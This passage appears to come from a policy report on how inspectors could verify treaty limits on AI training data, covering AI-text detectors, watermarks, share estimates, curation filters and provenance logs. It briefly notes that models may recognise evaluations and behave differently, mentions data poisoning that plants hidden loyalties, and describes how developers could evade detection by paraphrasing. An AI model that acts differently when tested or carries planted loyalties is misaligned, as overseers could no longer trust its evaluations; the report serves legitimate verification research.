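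To check the labels, a classifier has to run under the same protection as the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that a developer could calculate any function of a hidden dataset and release only the answer and a proof that it is correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that does this for functions an auditor chooses. The auditor could choose a classifier that estimates how much of the data is AI-generated.

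Proving the result for a whole corpus would be impractical. One system that Xia and colleagues review can prove 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, which is about the right size for a classifier. At that speed, one machine would need about 186,000 years for 17 trillion tokens. It would need only about eight days for 4,000 random documents of 500 tokens each, the minimum number that China requires human reviewers to read. A sample of that size would be enough for a rough check of a share cap, but not for finding a small restricted dataset. A trusted cluster could instead run the classifier over the whole corpus.

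Both sides also have to accept the classifier. The prover may suspect that the classifier will extract secrets and want to examine it first, but the verifier fears that the prover would then adjust the data until it passes. The order that Liang and colleagues use for models could help. The prover would commit to the corpus before the verifier reveals the classifier. The prover could then inspect the classifier but no longer change the data. Each classifier would work best the first time it is used, because the prover could prepare its next corpus with that classifier in mind, so the verifier would need to keep developing new ones.

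Classifiers also make mistakes, and a "fail" that nobody can examine would be a poor basis for accusing a state of cheating. An honest developer would want to show inspectors that the flagged pages were allowed, and a verifier would want to see them before acting. After a failed test, inspectors would therefore probably return to supervised reading, but of a few hundred pages instead of the whole corpus.

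## How can inspectors measure how much of a corpus is AI-generated?

To enforce a cap on the share of AI-generated text in a corpus, inspectors need to estimate that share. Scher has in mind two kinds of detectors. Some look for statistical patterns common to the output of language models. These work on text from any source but make mistakes. Others look for a watermark, a pattern deliberately added to a model's output. These are very reliable on long passages, but only if the text was watermarked when it was generated.

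### How detectors recognise AI text

A trained detector is a classifier that has been trained on labelled passages to tell human writing from AI writing. A statistical detector doesn't need labelled examples. It runs a passage through an ordinary language model and measures how well that model predicts each token. Language models tend to produce text that other language models also predict well, so a passage that is easy to predict is more likely to be AI-generated.

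Much of any passage is routine wording that both people and models use, so it reveals little about which of them wrote it. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses mainly on the 15% of tokens to which the scoring model assigned the lowest probability. In one test on news articles, the probability of these tokens was almost ten times as high in AI text as in human text. For the more predictable tokens, it was only about 1.4 times as high.

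Both kinds of detector produce a score, so someone has to decide what score counts as AI-generated. *Who Writes What* (2025) shows that this choice can greatly affect the results. With a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, eight open detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 99% on a standard benchmark.

### How accurate are they?

Detectors are very accurate on text from generators they were trained on. For *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) collected about a billion tokens of human writing from ten datasets, including blogs, essays, news articles and Reddit posts. They had 21 language models rewrite these texts or write new ones based on them, then trained detectors to label each token as human or AI. The best detector correctly labelled 99.6% of the tokens in a 100-million-token test set.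 The study is especially relevant to an agreement because it includes rewritten texts, and rephrased web pages are the main target of a share cap.

But the test set came from the same 21 models and ten datasets as the training data. Twenty were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the other was a small OpenAI model. A public detector that the researchers had not trained on this collection classified 88.0% of the test passages correctly, although it could read only the start of long ones. Its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 22% of the human passages.

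Inspectors could build a separate detector for every known generator, but combining the detectors can wrongly flag many human passages. Gromadzki and colleagues used 21 such detectors and counted a passage as AI-generated if any of them flagged it. The combination caught 98.8% of the AI passages, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 61% of the human ones, because each extra detector adds another chance of a false alarm.

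Detectors raise more false alarms on ordinary web pages than on benchmark texts. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026. They set their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, to a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts. On pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages.

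Detectors also miss a lot of AI text in some conditions. In a collection of non-English text, mostly by models from around 2023, the open Pangram detector found only 36% of the AI-generated items and the commercial one found 71%. The collection includes Chinese, German and Russian but not French, Japanese or Spanish.

Paraphrasing also weakens detection. Guo and colleagues measured how often their detector scored a random AI text higher than a random human one; guessing would achieve 50%. For scientific text written by GPT-5, the rate fell from 94% to 78% after GPT-5 paraphrased the text. On specialised financial text, every method they tested scored below 80%. These tests were small, with 150 human examples in each dataset. Short passages are harder to classify too because they contain less evidence, so Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, about 80 English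 words.

There is much less evidence on code and translation, although both are common in training data. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) tested a few dozen samples of human-written code from their own project and got a false positive rate of 6.7%, against a target of 5%. That test doesn't show how much AI-written code a detector would miss. Code is probably harder to classify than prose, because a programming language leaves the writer fewer choices. For translations, a detector's score doesn't show whether a model translated a person's words or wrote the text itself.

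### Watermarks

In a well-known scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the generator adds a watermark as it chooses each token:

1. It combines a secret key with the previous token to get a seed for a random-number generator.
2. It uses that seed to divide its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, which could each contain half of the tokens.
3. It makes the green tokens slightly more likely and then chooses a token as usual.

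The lists change at every step, so a reader doesn't notice any pattern. Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. A person who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about half the time. If a passage has T tokens and G of them are green, the test score is:

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T / 2)

The score, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the green token count exceeds the count expected by chance. Suppose 140 of 200 tokens are green. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 5.7. The probability of getting so many green tokens by chance is below one in ten million. With 14 green tokens out of 20, the proportion is the same but the probability is about 6%, so the test needs reasonably long passages. It also works less well on code and other predictable text, because when only one token makes sense, the generator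 has to use it whether it is green or red.

A watermark test can identify only text from a generator that added a watermark, and the inspector needs the key or help from someone who has it. Guo and colleagues cite 2025 tests that found no statistically significant sign of watermarks in popular public models. Rewriting the text can also weaken a watermark. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

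An agreement could require every approved generator to add a watermark and give inspectors the keys. That would help them count the declared synthetic data and identify chatbot text that a developer had scraped from the web. It would do little to catch a prover that secretly used its own generator without a watermark. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model can write useful training data, and a prover could easily run a model of that size itself. Watermarked data can also leave traces in a model trained on it, but looking for those traces tests the model rather than the corpus.

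### Will detection fail as models improve?

Developers train language models to imitate human writing, so detectors might have less and less to find. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains the mathematical limit. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a person or a model, and a perfect detector knows exactly how likely each of them is to write it. The detector picks the likelier author, but it will sometimes be wrong if both could have written the same text. Its average error is:

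lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − D)

D is the total variation distance, which measures how much the two sources differ. It is 0 if they produce every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both. If D is 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. If D is 0.1, the error rate rises to 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues connected the limits of detection to this distance and showed in experiments that paraphrasing can make AI text much harder to detect.

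Chakraborty and colleagues studied how much more text a detector needs when AI and human writing differ only slightly. Suppose a weak detector flags 55% of AI passages and 45% of human ones. On a single passage, it is only slightly better than chance. But if an inspector has 1,000 independent passages and knows that they all came from the same source, the detector should flag about 550 if the source is a model and about 450 if it is a person. An inspector who guesses "model" when the count is above 500 and "person" otherwise will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

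As Schnell points out, the two results are compatible. Detection becomes impossible only if the difference between human and AI text disappears. Until then, more text can help, and a corpus contains billions of passages. But a corpus is usually a mixture of human and AI text, so inspectors have to estimate the share of each, which requires knowing the detector's error rates. If the weak detector flags 46% of human passages and inspectors assume it flags 45%, they would estimate that an entirely human corpus was 10% AI-generated. Checking a million more passages would reduce the random error in that estimate but wouldn't correct the bias.

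These error rates vary between groups of writers. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them on average. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI-written wording. These detectors are old, and another team found no such bias in detectors it built specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardised test. But an agreement would cover corpora from many countries, and a detector calibrated on American newspapers could make a corpus with a lot of second-language English look synthetic.

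### From flagged pages to a share

Estimating the AI-generated share of a corpus is easier than deciding whether AI wrote a particular page. Schnell gives an example in which 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, and a detector catches 95% of the AI essays but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so a flagged essay has only a 16% chance of being AI-generated. An inspector couldn't fairly accuse anyone over a single flagged essay, but could still calculate the AI-generated share correctly because the detector's error rates are known.

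The detection rate is the fraction of AI text that a detector flags. The flagged part of a corpus consists of the AI text it catches and the human text it wrongly flags:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Rearranging gives a formula known as the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

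In Schnell's example, the detector flags 5.9% of the essays, so the estimate is 0.9 ÷ 90, or 1%, which is exactly right.

Suppose an agreement caps AI-generated text at 10% of a corpus, and a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 15% of the corpus. The estimated AI-generated share is (15 − 1) ÷ (95 − 1), or 14.9%, which exceeds the cap. For a random sample of 4,000 documents, the minimum that China's standard requires human reviewers to read, the sampling error would be only about 1.2 percentage points either way.

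If someone rewrote the AI text and this cut the detection rate to 50%, the detector would flag only 8.3% of the same corpus. Inspectors who still assumed a 95% detection rate would estimate the share at 7.8%, and the corpus would pass. If they knew the real rate, they would get 14.9% again, but they can't tell from the flags alone that the rate has dropped.

Inspectors can measure a detector's false positives by running it on pages from before AI text was common, but they have no similar way to measure how much AI text it misses. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) faced the same problem with university applications. The study checked false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, but could not meaningfully estimate how many AI essays the detectors missed, because the researchers didn't know which applicants had used AI.

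As a partial solution, inspectors could take old pages from the prover's own corpus, have several known generators rephrase them, and count how many the detector finds. This would give a detection rate for the corpus's subjects and languages, but it would not show how the detector performs on text produced with a generator or instructions that the prover had kept secret.

Two good methods can disagree even when no one has tried to hide AI text. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used two methods to estimate the share of computer science papers on a preprint server that were AI-generated. Alpha estimates the share for a whole group of papers from their adjectives, without judging each paper, while Pangram is a commercial detector. For review papers from 2025, Alpha gave 28.2% and Pangram gave 43.3%. The Alpha figure already includes the Rogan-Gladen correction,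 which was needed because Alpha had estimated that 13.1% of review papers from before ChatGPT were AI-generated. If an agreement capped AI-generated text at 35%, a corpus of these papers would comply according to Alpha but not according to Pangram.

### Scoring the corpus as a whole

SynthSentry, released in September 2026, also scores a whole corpus. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly phrase frequencies fall among rare phrases, and how much predictability scores from three small language models differ. AI text should have a less varied vocabulary, fewer rare phrases, and smaller differences between the models' scores. SynthSentry combines these measurements into one number, the corpus's distance from a reference collection of human text.

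There is still very little evidence that SynthSentry works. In the main test, Myakala and colleagues made 36 tiny corpora of 20 documents each by mixing human sentences with repetitive ones they had written themselves to imitate bad AI text. The score ranked the corpora well, with a 0.93 correlation to the true share, but vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.97. They also tested text from real generators, but the largest had only 135 million parameters. They didn't compare SynthSentry with standard detectors, and they assumed that nobody was trying to evade it. The score also ranks corpora by how contaminated they seem without giving a percentage, so inspectors couldn't compare it directly with a cap.

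When Myakala and colleagues set a detector's threshold using the same small sample that defined normal human text, the false positive rate on legal, clinical and encyclopaedic text was 21% instead of the intended 5%. Using a separate sample of 100 documents to set the threshold reduced the rate to 4.4%. Most of the text came from templates, so the exact figures may not hold for real documents. Even so, inspectors should probably calibrate a detector separately for each kind of text, on documents they haven't used to build it.

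### AI text already on the web

A developer can exceed a cap on the share of AI-generated text in its corpus without generating any text itself. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The figure was close to zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has risen by about 8 percentage points a year. If a developer took half its pages from that snapshot and half from purely human sources, about 12% of its pages would contain AI text, exceeding a 10% cap. The same mix using a snapshot from a year later would probably have a higher share.

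The estimate varies widely with the source of the pages. It is 29.5% for .com addresses but about 6% for .edu and .gov, and 32.8% for pages only in English but 17.0% for pages with no English. These figures count pages, whereas a cap would probably count tokens. The survey counts a page in full even if AI edited only one paragraph, so the share of tokens could be well below 24%. The developer's filtering would also change the share. Removing spam may remove a lot of AI text, but a filter that selects for clean, well-organised prose may keep it.

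*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages from July 2026. That is less than a third of the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same open Pangram detector. The teams chose different thresholds and different pages, and Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct their figure for detector errors. The lack of correction alone could hardly explain the gap, because with a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages to flag only 10% of pages when the true share was 32.8%.

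New pages contain much more AI text than old ones. Pew Research Center's methodology gives a figure of 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, and cites a separate study of the Internet Archive that found the same percentage among newly published websites. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a higher estimate from the company Graphite, which analysed 65,000 web addresses and found that about half of new articles had been AI-generated since November 2024. Graphite's estimate covers only articles and used a different detector.

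Inspectors can be fairly sure that the recent web contains a lot of AI text, but they can't say exactly how much. If a cap applied to all AI text in a corpus, whether a developer complied would depend partly on when it had downloaded its web pages. Raising the cap to around 30% to allow for this would defeat its purpose, because developers could then use old human text and fill the whole allowance with pages rephrased by AI.

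### Would a cut-off date help?

If an agreement counted older web pages as human-written, inspectors would only need to run the detector on newer material. With a cut-off at the end of 2021, the pages counted as human-written would contain almost no AI text. A few people were already publishing the output of earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, but Visokay and colleagues consider the amount negligible.

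To date a web page, inspectors should rely on an outside archive, which is much better evidence than the page's own date. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl have a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center, and a prover could change the date in its own copy. Common Crawl publishes its snapshots, so an inspector can check whether the prover's copy of a page matches one saved in 2021. Software could do this for a whole corpus by comparing hashes, if the prover kept the original text as well as the cleaned version. The comparison would also catch a page that a model had rephrased, because the wording would no longer match.

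This would work less well for books, private databases and other material that no public archive holds. A library or publisher may be able to confirm a book's date, but there may be nobody outside the developer's company who can confirm the dates of its internal documents.

The bigger drawback is that old data goes out of date. A model trained only on text from before 2022 would lack information about later events, scientific results and software. Developers will therefore want some newer text, and inspectors will need detectors to check it. The agreement could set a separate, higher cap on AI text for this part of the corpus, based on how much the same detector flags in an ordinary crawl from the same month. If it flags 25% of the ordinary crawl and 50% of the developer's recent pages, the developer probably added or selected a lot of AI text. Using the same detector for both would cancel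 out some of its errors, although the developer's choice of websites and languages could also explain part of the difference.

### What cap could detectors support?

Suppose an agreement caps synthetic text at 10%, exempts matched pages from before the cut-off, and has inspectors act only if their estimate reaches 15%. The five-point margin would cover both a sampling error of about one point and the error from assuming a false positive rate of 1% when the real rate is 4.5%, a mistake inspectors could have made with the English pages in Visokay and colleagues' study. All the rows below use a false positive rate of 1%. Inspectors assume a detection rate of 95%, but in some cases the real rate is lower.

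| True synthetic share | Real detection rate | Flagged share | Inspectors' estimate | Do they act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 10.4% | 10.0% | No |
| 20% | 95% | 19.8% | 20.0% | Yes |
| 20% | 50% | 10.8% | 10.4% | No |
| 30% | 50% | 15.7% | 15.6% | Yes |
| 30% | 36% | 11.5% | 11.2% | No |
| 40% | 50% | 20.6% | 20.9% | Yes |

With a detection rate of at least 50%, inspectors would catch any share above about 29%. They would catch the 40% share in Arcee AI's Trinity corpus and the mixture that Kang and colleagues found best for training, which barely exceeds that threshold. A prover could still go well over the cap, to somewhere between 15% and 29%, without being caught. At the 36% detection rate that the open Pangram detector achieved on non-English text, even a 30% share would pass inspection.

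For long passages of English prose, current detectors could probably support a cap of about 10% with a five-point margin, as long as negotiators accept that the effective limit may be nearly 30% for a prover that disguises its data. They couldn't support a cap of 1% or 2%, because an error of one or two points in the false positive rate would be as large as the cap. Bilingual pages need their own calibration before any cap is fair. If a detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of human-written bilingual pages and inspectors assumed a false positive rate of 1%, they would estimate that a purely human collection was 29% synthetic. For code, there isn't enough evidence to choose a margin. Even for English prose, an estimate of 16% would be a reason to ask for the developer's records and read a sample of the flagged pages, but it would be too weak on its own to justify accusing a state of cheating.

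## Can inspectors tell that training data has been improved?

A developer can make a corpus far more useful without adding AI-written text, by picking better pages, deleting duplicates, changing the proportions of different sources, or showing the model its data in a better order. Every page stays as a person wrote it, so detectors of AI text don't help. Scher warns that such improvements could be difficult to detect.

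### A filter that changes no page

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, shows how much a developer can gain from selection alone. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), looks for web pages that resemble benchmark questions:

1. A model turns the benchmark questions and 10 million sample pages into lists of numbers, so that software can measure how similar any two texts are.
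2. For each question, the software ranks the sample pages by similarity. A page's score is its best rank for any question.
3. A small, fast classifier learns to recognise pages in the top tenth and then scores the whole crawl.
4. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, up to 10% of the tokens, and discards the rest.

The researchers trained more than 500 models with this and other filters. On one lightly cleaned web crawl, models trained on BETR's selection needed only 21% of the computation to match models trained on the whole crawl. The improvement comes entirely from leaving pages out, so an inspector who opened any page in the selection would find an ordinary web page, identical to the copy in the crawl. Even the top-ranked pages only moderately resembled the benchmark questions, so the corpus wouldn't look like a collection of test questions.

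### Comparing the corpus with a frozen reference

Inspectors could keep a typical corpus from before the agreement and measure how far a new one departs from it. Baker and colleagues suggest suitable measurements, including how often each token appears and how accurately an existing model predicts the data. They propose these for finding malicious data, such as material that plants a backdoor or disguises what a model is learning, so using them to find improvements extends their idea. Inspectors could also measure the mix of topics and the number of duplicates. These measurements take little compute, since the most demanding step is running a small model over the text.

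Such a comparison would easily show that two corpora differ. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) studied C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three corpora made by filtering Common Crawl in similar ways. A 160-million-parameter classifier, given one passage at a time, identified the right corpus 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. On a simpler test with only C4 and FineWeb, it scored 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Given a few hundred passages from the same corpus, the classifier would almost never be wrong.

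But a different corpus isn't necessarily a better one. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and other formatting, their classifier's accuracy at telling C4 from FineWeb fell from 87% to 72%, so part of what it had learned was layout. A developer who switched to new software for extracting text from web pages could therefore be flagged without having improved the data. Baker and colleagues add that languages, regions, unusual uses and new methods can all make an honest developer's data look unexpected.

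The size of a difference between two datasets is also a poor guide to its value. In the Apple experiments, one version of BETR and an older filter, DCLM-Baseline, overlapped on only 32% of the pages they ranked in the top tenth, yet they produced almost equally capable models. Two versions of BETR overlapped more, at 47%, but produced models with different strengths. A reference model's loss is no better a guide, because simple, repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not it is worth learning from.

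Changes in the proportions of sources can be hard to spot from individual passages. Mansour and Heckel point out that if two corpora draw on the same sources in different amounts, a passage from a shared source could belong to either. Inspectors would have to sort the whole corpus by source and compare the totals.

None of these statistics show the order of the training data, but the seed in Choi and colleagues' protocol stops a developer from arranging the pages to suit the model. The developer could still train on one batch before another, but the training transcript would show that choice.

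### Reviewing the curation software

Scher proposes that an AI system screen all production and research code at high-risk organisations, and that inspectors review training on monitored chips for new methods. Either review could include the software that selects and cleans data. Inspectors would compare the code and logs with the list of permitted methods, then rerun the software on a random sample of raw pages to see whether it kept and discarded the same ones as before. If an undeclared step had changed the outcome for 0.5% of pages, a sample of 1,000 would have a 99% chance of including at least one such page.

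Rerunning a filter takes little compute, but the developer would have to store the pages the filter removed, which can be most of the crawl. Checking how duplicates were removed is harder, because whether a page is a duplicate depends on all the other pages.

A bigger problem is that the code may contain little of what makes a filter valuable. BETR and DCLM-Baseline both score pages with the same simple type of classifier and, in the main comparison, keep the top 10% of tokens. But DCLM-Baseline's classifier learned from Reddit explanations and chatbot-style answers, while BETR's learned from pages that resembled benchmark questions. On the same crawl, models trained on BETR's selection needed only 55% as much computation to match models trained on DCLM-Baseline's. A reviewer who read only the filtering code would see almost no difference between the two methods. A list of permitted methods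 would therefore have to specify the exact trained classifier, which inspectors could identify by its hash, and the share of pages it keeps.

Code review also exposes trade secrets, although Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could limit this by reporting only possible violations. The reviewer would have to be competent, hard to trick and unlikely to sabotage the inspection, and inspectors would need to know that it had examined all the relevant code. Baker and colleagues suggest storing data and code securely so that inspectors can examine them again when methods improve. That might deter a state from a violation that would take years to benefit it, even if today's reviewers would miss the violation.

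### Training small models on both corpora

Inspectors could instead measure how the data affects a model's performance. They would take equal random samples of the declared and reference corpora, train an identical small model on each in a trusted cluster, and compare the scores. Developers already choose data in much this way. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes training a small model on each of two datasets, then training the large model on the dataset that produced the better small model. Using this method to verify an agreement is an inference from this research, not an established proposal.

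The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to define which methods count as improvements. An agreement could simply limit how much better a corpus may be than the reference. However, results from small models don't always predict results from large ones.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora. Of two corpora, the one that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. The whole project took about 820,000 hours of H100 time, but a single comparison takes far less. By the usual estimate, sixteen H100s could train one of the 150-million-parameter models in about a quarter of an hour, so ten runs on each of the two corpora would take less than five hours.

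Repeated runs are necessary because scores vary by chance. At the largest size, the standard deviation between runs on a single benchmark was sometimes as high as 2 percentage points. With that much variation and ten runs per corpus, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. BETR's selection raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 56.0% to 62.3%. A gain of that size would be obvious, but a one-point gain could easily be chance.

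The small models' training settings also matter. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a web corpus with a version that had more repetition removed. The original did better at one learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, but the other version did better at a slightly higher rate. Different corpora suit different learning rates, and developers tune the rate to their final corpus, so a test at a single standard rate can give the wrong answer about which corpus is better.

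Wang and colleagues found that simply lowering the learning rate of small models makes them better at predicting how corpora will rank when used to train larger models. They ranked 23 corpora with small models and compared the result with the ranking from larger models, each tuned for its own corpus. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. At much lower rates it rose above 0.92, even though the small models learned less.

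*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs much less computation. It gives a small model a worked solution and measures how often the next token is among the model's top five predictions. Small models can differ in how well they predict the solution even if none of them can solve the problem. On the DataDecide corpora, this method picked the better of two corpora more than 85% of the time, using about 1/100,000 of the computation needed to train the 1-billion-parameter model.

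So the test is feasible for inspectors, and it would probably reveal a large general improvement. It works less well for the abilities that are likely to matter most to an agreement. In DataDecide, the researchers could use small models to predict accuracy on two programming benchmarks once they adopted a more sensitive measure, but their predictions for mathematics stayed close to guessing. Patel and colleagues haven't shown that their method can choose data for hard reasoning tasks. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because BETR's saving over unfiltered data ranged from 1.8-fold on one to 10.4-fold on another. Inspectors would need a broad set of questions that the developer hadn't seen.

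Inspectors can also make errors because the best filter depends on the scale of training. The Apple researchers found it best to keep only the top 3% of the data at 10^20 operations, but the top 30% at 10^23. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that, with enough computation and limited data, the best filter is no filter. Inspectors testing on small models could therefore see a major improvement from a very strict filter that is useless to the developer, and underestimate a looser filter designed for a large run.

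Random sampling also removes any benefit from the order of the data, and it would almost certainly miss a set of a thousand potent examples. Wang and colleagues tested only training that uses each item once, so their remedy may not work when developers repeat data. Even an honest developer might fail the test, because a corpus with newer pages should do better than an old reference corpus on questions about recent events.

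### Looking for unexplained capability gains

Scher's catalogue of verification methods includes testing whether finished models are more capable than their known inputs can explain. If a developer declares 10^23 operations and permitted methods, but the model performs like one trained with five times as many operations, the declaration is incomplete. This is the only one of the four tests that could detect every kind of improvement, including a better ordering of the training data and a small set of potent examples. It requires few resources once inspectors have access to the model and a reliable forecast of how it should perform.

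The forecast is the weak point. Scher notes that researchers lack a strong basis for predicting capabilities from training inputs. Patel and colleagues cite Lourie and colleagues, who found that only a minority of the formulas for predicting benchmark scores from smaller models work reliably at larger scales.

In their own experiment, they used early checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its final scores on ten benchmarks, after about 18 times as much training. Predictions based on computation were off by an average of 5.5 percentage points. Predictions based on how well the model followed worked solutions were off by an average of 2.4 points, but inspectors would need the early checkpoints to make them.

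In the Apple experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens scored 63.3% with unfiltered data and 66.5% with BETR's selection. The benchmarks were different, but the comparison suggests that a forecast based on computation could miss the effect of a very good filter. Inspectors would also be judging an unfamiliar model, which is harder than forecasting later scores for one they have already watched.

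A high score doesn't show that the developer improved its data either. The developer may have found a better algorithm or used more computation than it declared. If the agreement restricts data, algorithms and computation, inspectors would still have reason to investigate, but they couldn't tell from the score which rule the developer had broken.

A low score can also be misleading because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. Scher says that evaluation methods robust to this don't yet exist, citing Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview as part of the evidence. He therefore treats test results as a reason to investigate further, never as definitive evidence.

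### Should an agreement regulate the process instead?

All four tests would be easier to interpret if developers could use only listed datasets and methods. The technical body in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already keeps a list of approved methods for larger runs. If it also listed datasets, a trusted cluster could hash the declared corpus and compare it with the list. Inspectors would then only have to check that the data was permitted, instead of judging whether it was better than it should be.

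The list would have to be strict to work. A developer who could use any part of a listed dataset could improve it by selection, and one who could combine datasets freely could improve the mixture. The rule would need to fix which pages developers use, in what proportions and how many times, and let the random seed set the order. Every developer would then train on one of a few standard corpora. That would hurt anyone with a legitimate need for unusual data, such as a hospital or a team working on a language with few speakers, so the technical body would have to grant exceptions and examine each one. It would also have to update the corpora and decide how good each new version should be, which would give it control over how fast permitted models improved.

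Listing datasets wouldn't stop people from discovering better filters. Scher cites Barnett's estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But to use a new filter in a large training run, a developer would have to bring the resulting corpus to a monitored data centre, where it wouldn't match the list.

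For pre-training, this makes it better to regulate the process, because a mismatched hash is much clearer evidence than a score a few points too high. Inspectors would still need to test finished models, since the checks on the training transcript could miss a small undeclared addition. Reinforcement learning would need a separate list of approved tasks and graders, and a better set of tasks can be as valuable as a better corpus.

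## Can inspectors confirm where data came from and which model generated it?

An agreement could list approved datasets and generators, but inspectors can enforce the list only if they know where each item in a corpus came from. They can rarely tell from the text alone, because two models can write the same sentence and a page from a book may look just like a page from a website. Inspectors therefore have to start from the developer's records and find ways to test them.

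### Tracing a sample of the data

Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover show where a random sample of its data came from. For a web page, the prover could state the page's position in a large public dataset, where an inspector can look it up. For purchased data, the seller could confirm that it supplied the item. For synthetic data, the prover could provide the program that generated it.

If the prover has lied about the origin of 1% of its items, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those items. The same sample would almost certainly miss a thousand such items in a full corpus. But inspectors could trace every item in a small declared dataset. At two minutes per item, one person could trace the thousand reasoning examples that improved Qwen2.5 in about 33 hours.

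Even a correct answer about where data came from can mislead inspectors, because someone may have tampered with the source. Baker and colleagues point out that the creator of a public dataset, or of a web page included in one, could have hidden a message there for the prover to use later. The simplest defence may be to accept only public datasets so old that planning a violation around them would take impractically long. Like the cut-off date for human-written text, this would prevent developers from using recent material.

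Sellers could also lie for the prover, especially if they are in the same country. Baker and colleagues think a whistleblower programme might catch this if enough sellers are involved. Synthetic data may really come from the stated program, but that program could be designed to produce something forbidden, so inspectors would also have to audit the program or its output.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

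Tracing data is much easier if the developer records each item's origin on arrival. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that AI companies track all their training data in a tamper-proof way. The paper addresses attackers, such as foreign hackers or disloyal employees, who might slip in data that gives a model a hidden loyalty. A complete log would make it harder to add untracked data, and the company could use the saved data in later audits of the model.

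One common design is a chain of hashes. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, and the inspector keeps a copy of the latest hash. If the prover changes an old entry, every later hash changes, and the last one no longer matches the inspector's copy. For a synthetic item, the entry would need to identify the generator by a hash of its weights and record the prompt, settings, random seed and output.

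Inspectors can use the log to confirm only that the entries haven't changed since the prover wrote them. The prover could have trained on data it never logged, a problem that training transcripts and replayed updates address. The entries could also have been false from the start. To detect that, inspectors need evidence from someone other than the prover, or a way to test an entry themselves.

Forethought thinks companies will probably have such tracking by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, partly because AI will speed up the engineering. But it warns that they may need to start building the infrastructure well in advance. There is a similar reason for an agreement to require logs early, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the origin of synthetic text years later.

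### Outputs with a signature

If another company runs the generator, that company can keep its own log and sign every output with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the company issued exactly that text. A signature from Google on the thousand reasoning traces, which came from a Google model, would have been good evidence of their origin.

Developers usually clean generated text before training on it, and changing even one comma invalidates the signature. They would have to keep the signed original and the cleaning software so that an inspector could repeat the cleaning and compare the result with the corpus.

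A signature also shows only that the operator vouches for the text, which is weak evidence when the prover runs its own generator, as many developers do. Secure hardware could instead attest that a particular model produced the output. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as feasible in the near term, because cloud companies already have the underlying hardware and only need to connect it to the services that customers use. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document such a feature, and Google's and Amazon's model services don't offer it. Developers could probably still comply with a mandate that took effect in two or three years. The evidence would be weaker if the prover were a state, which might extract the signing keys from machines it owns.

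### Running the generator again

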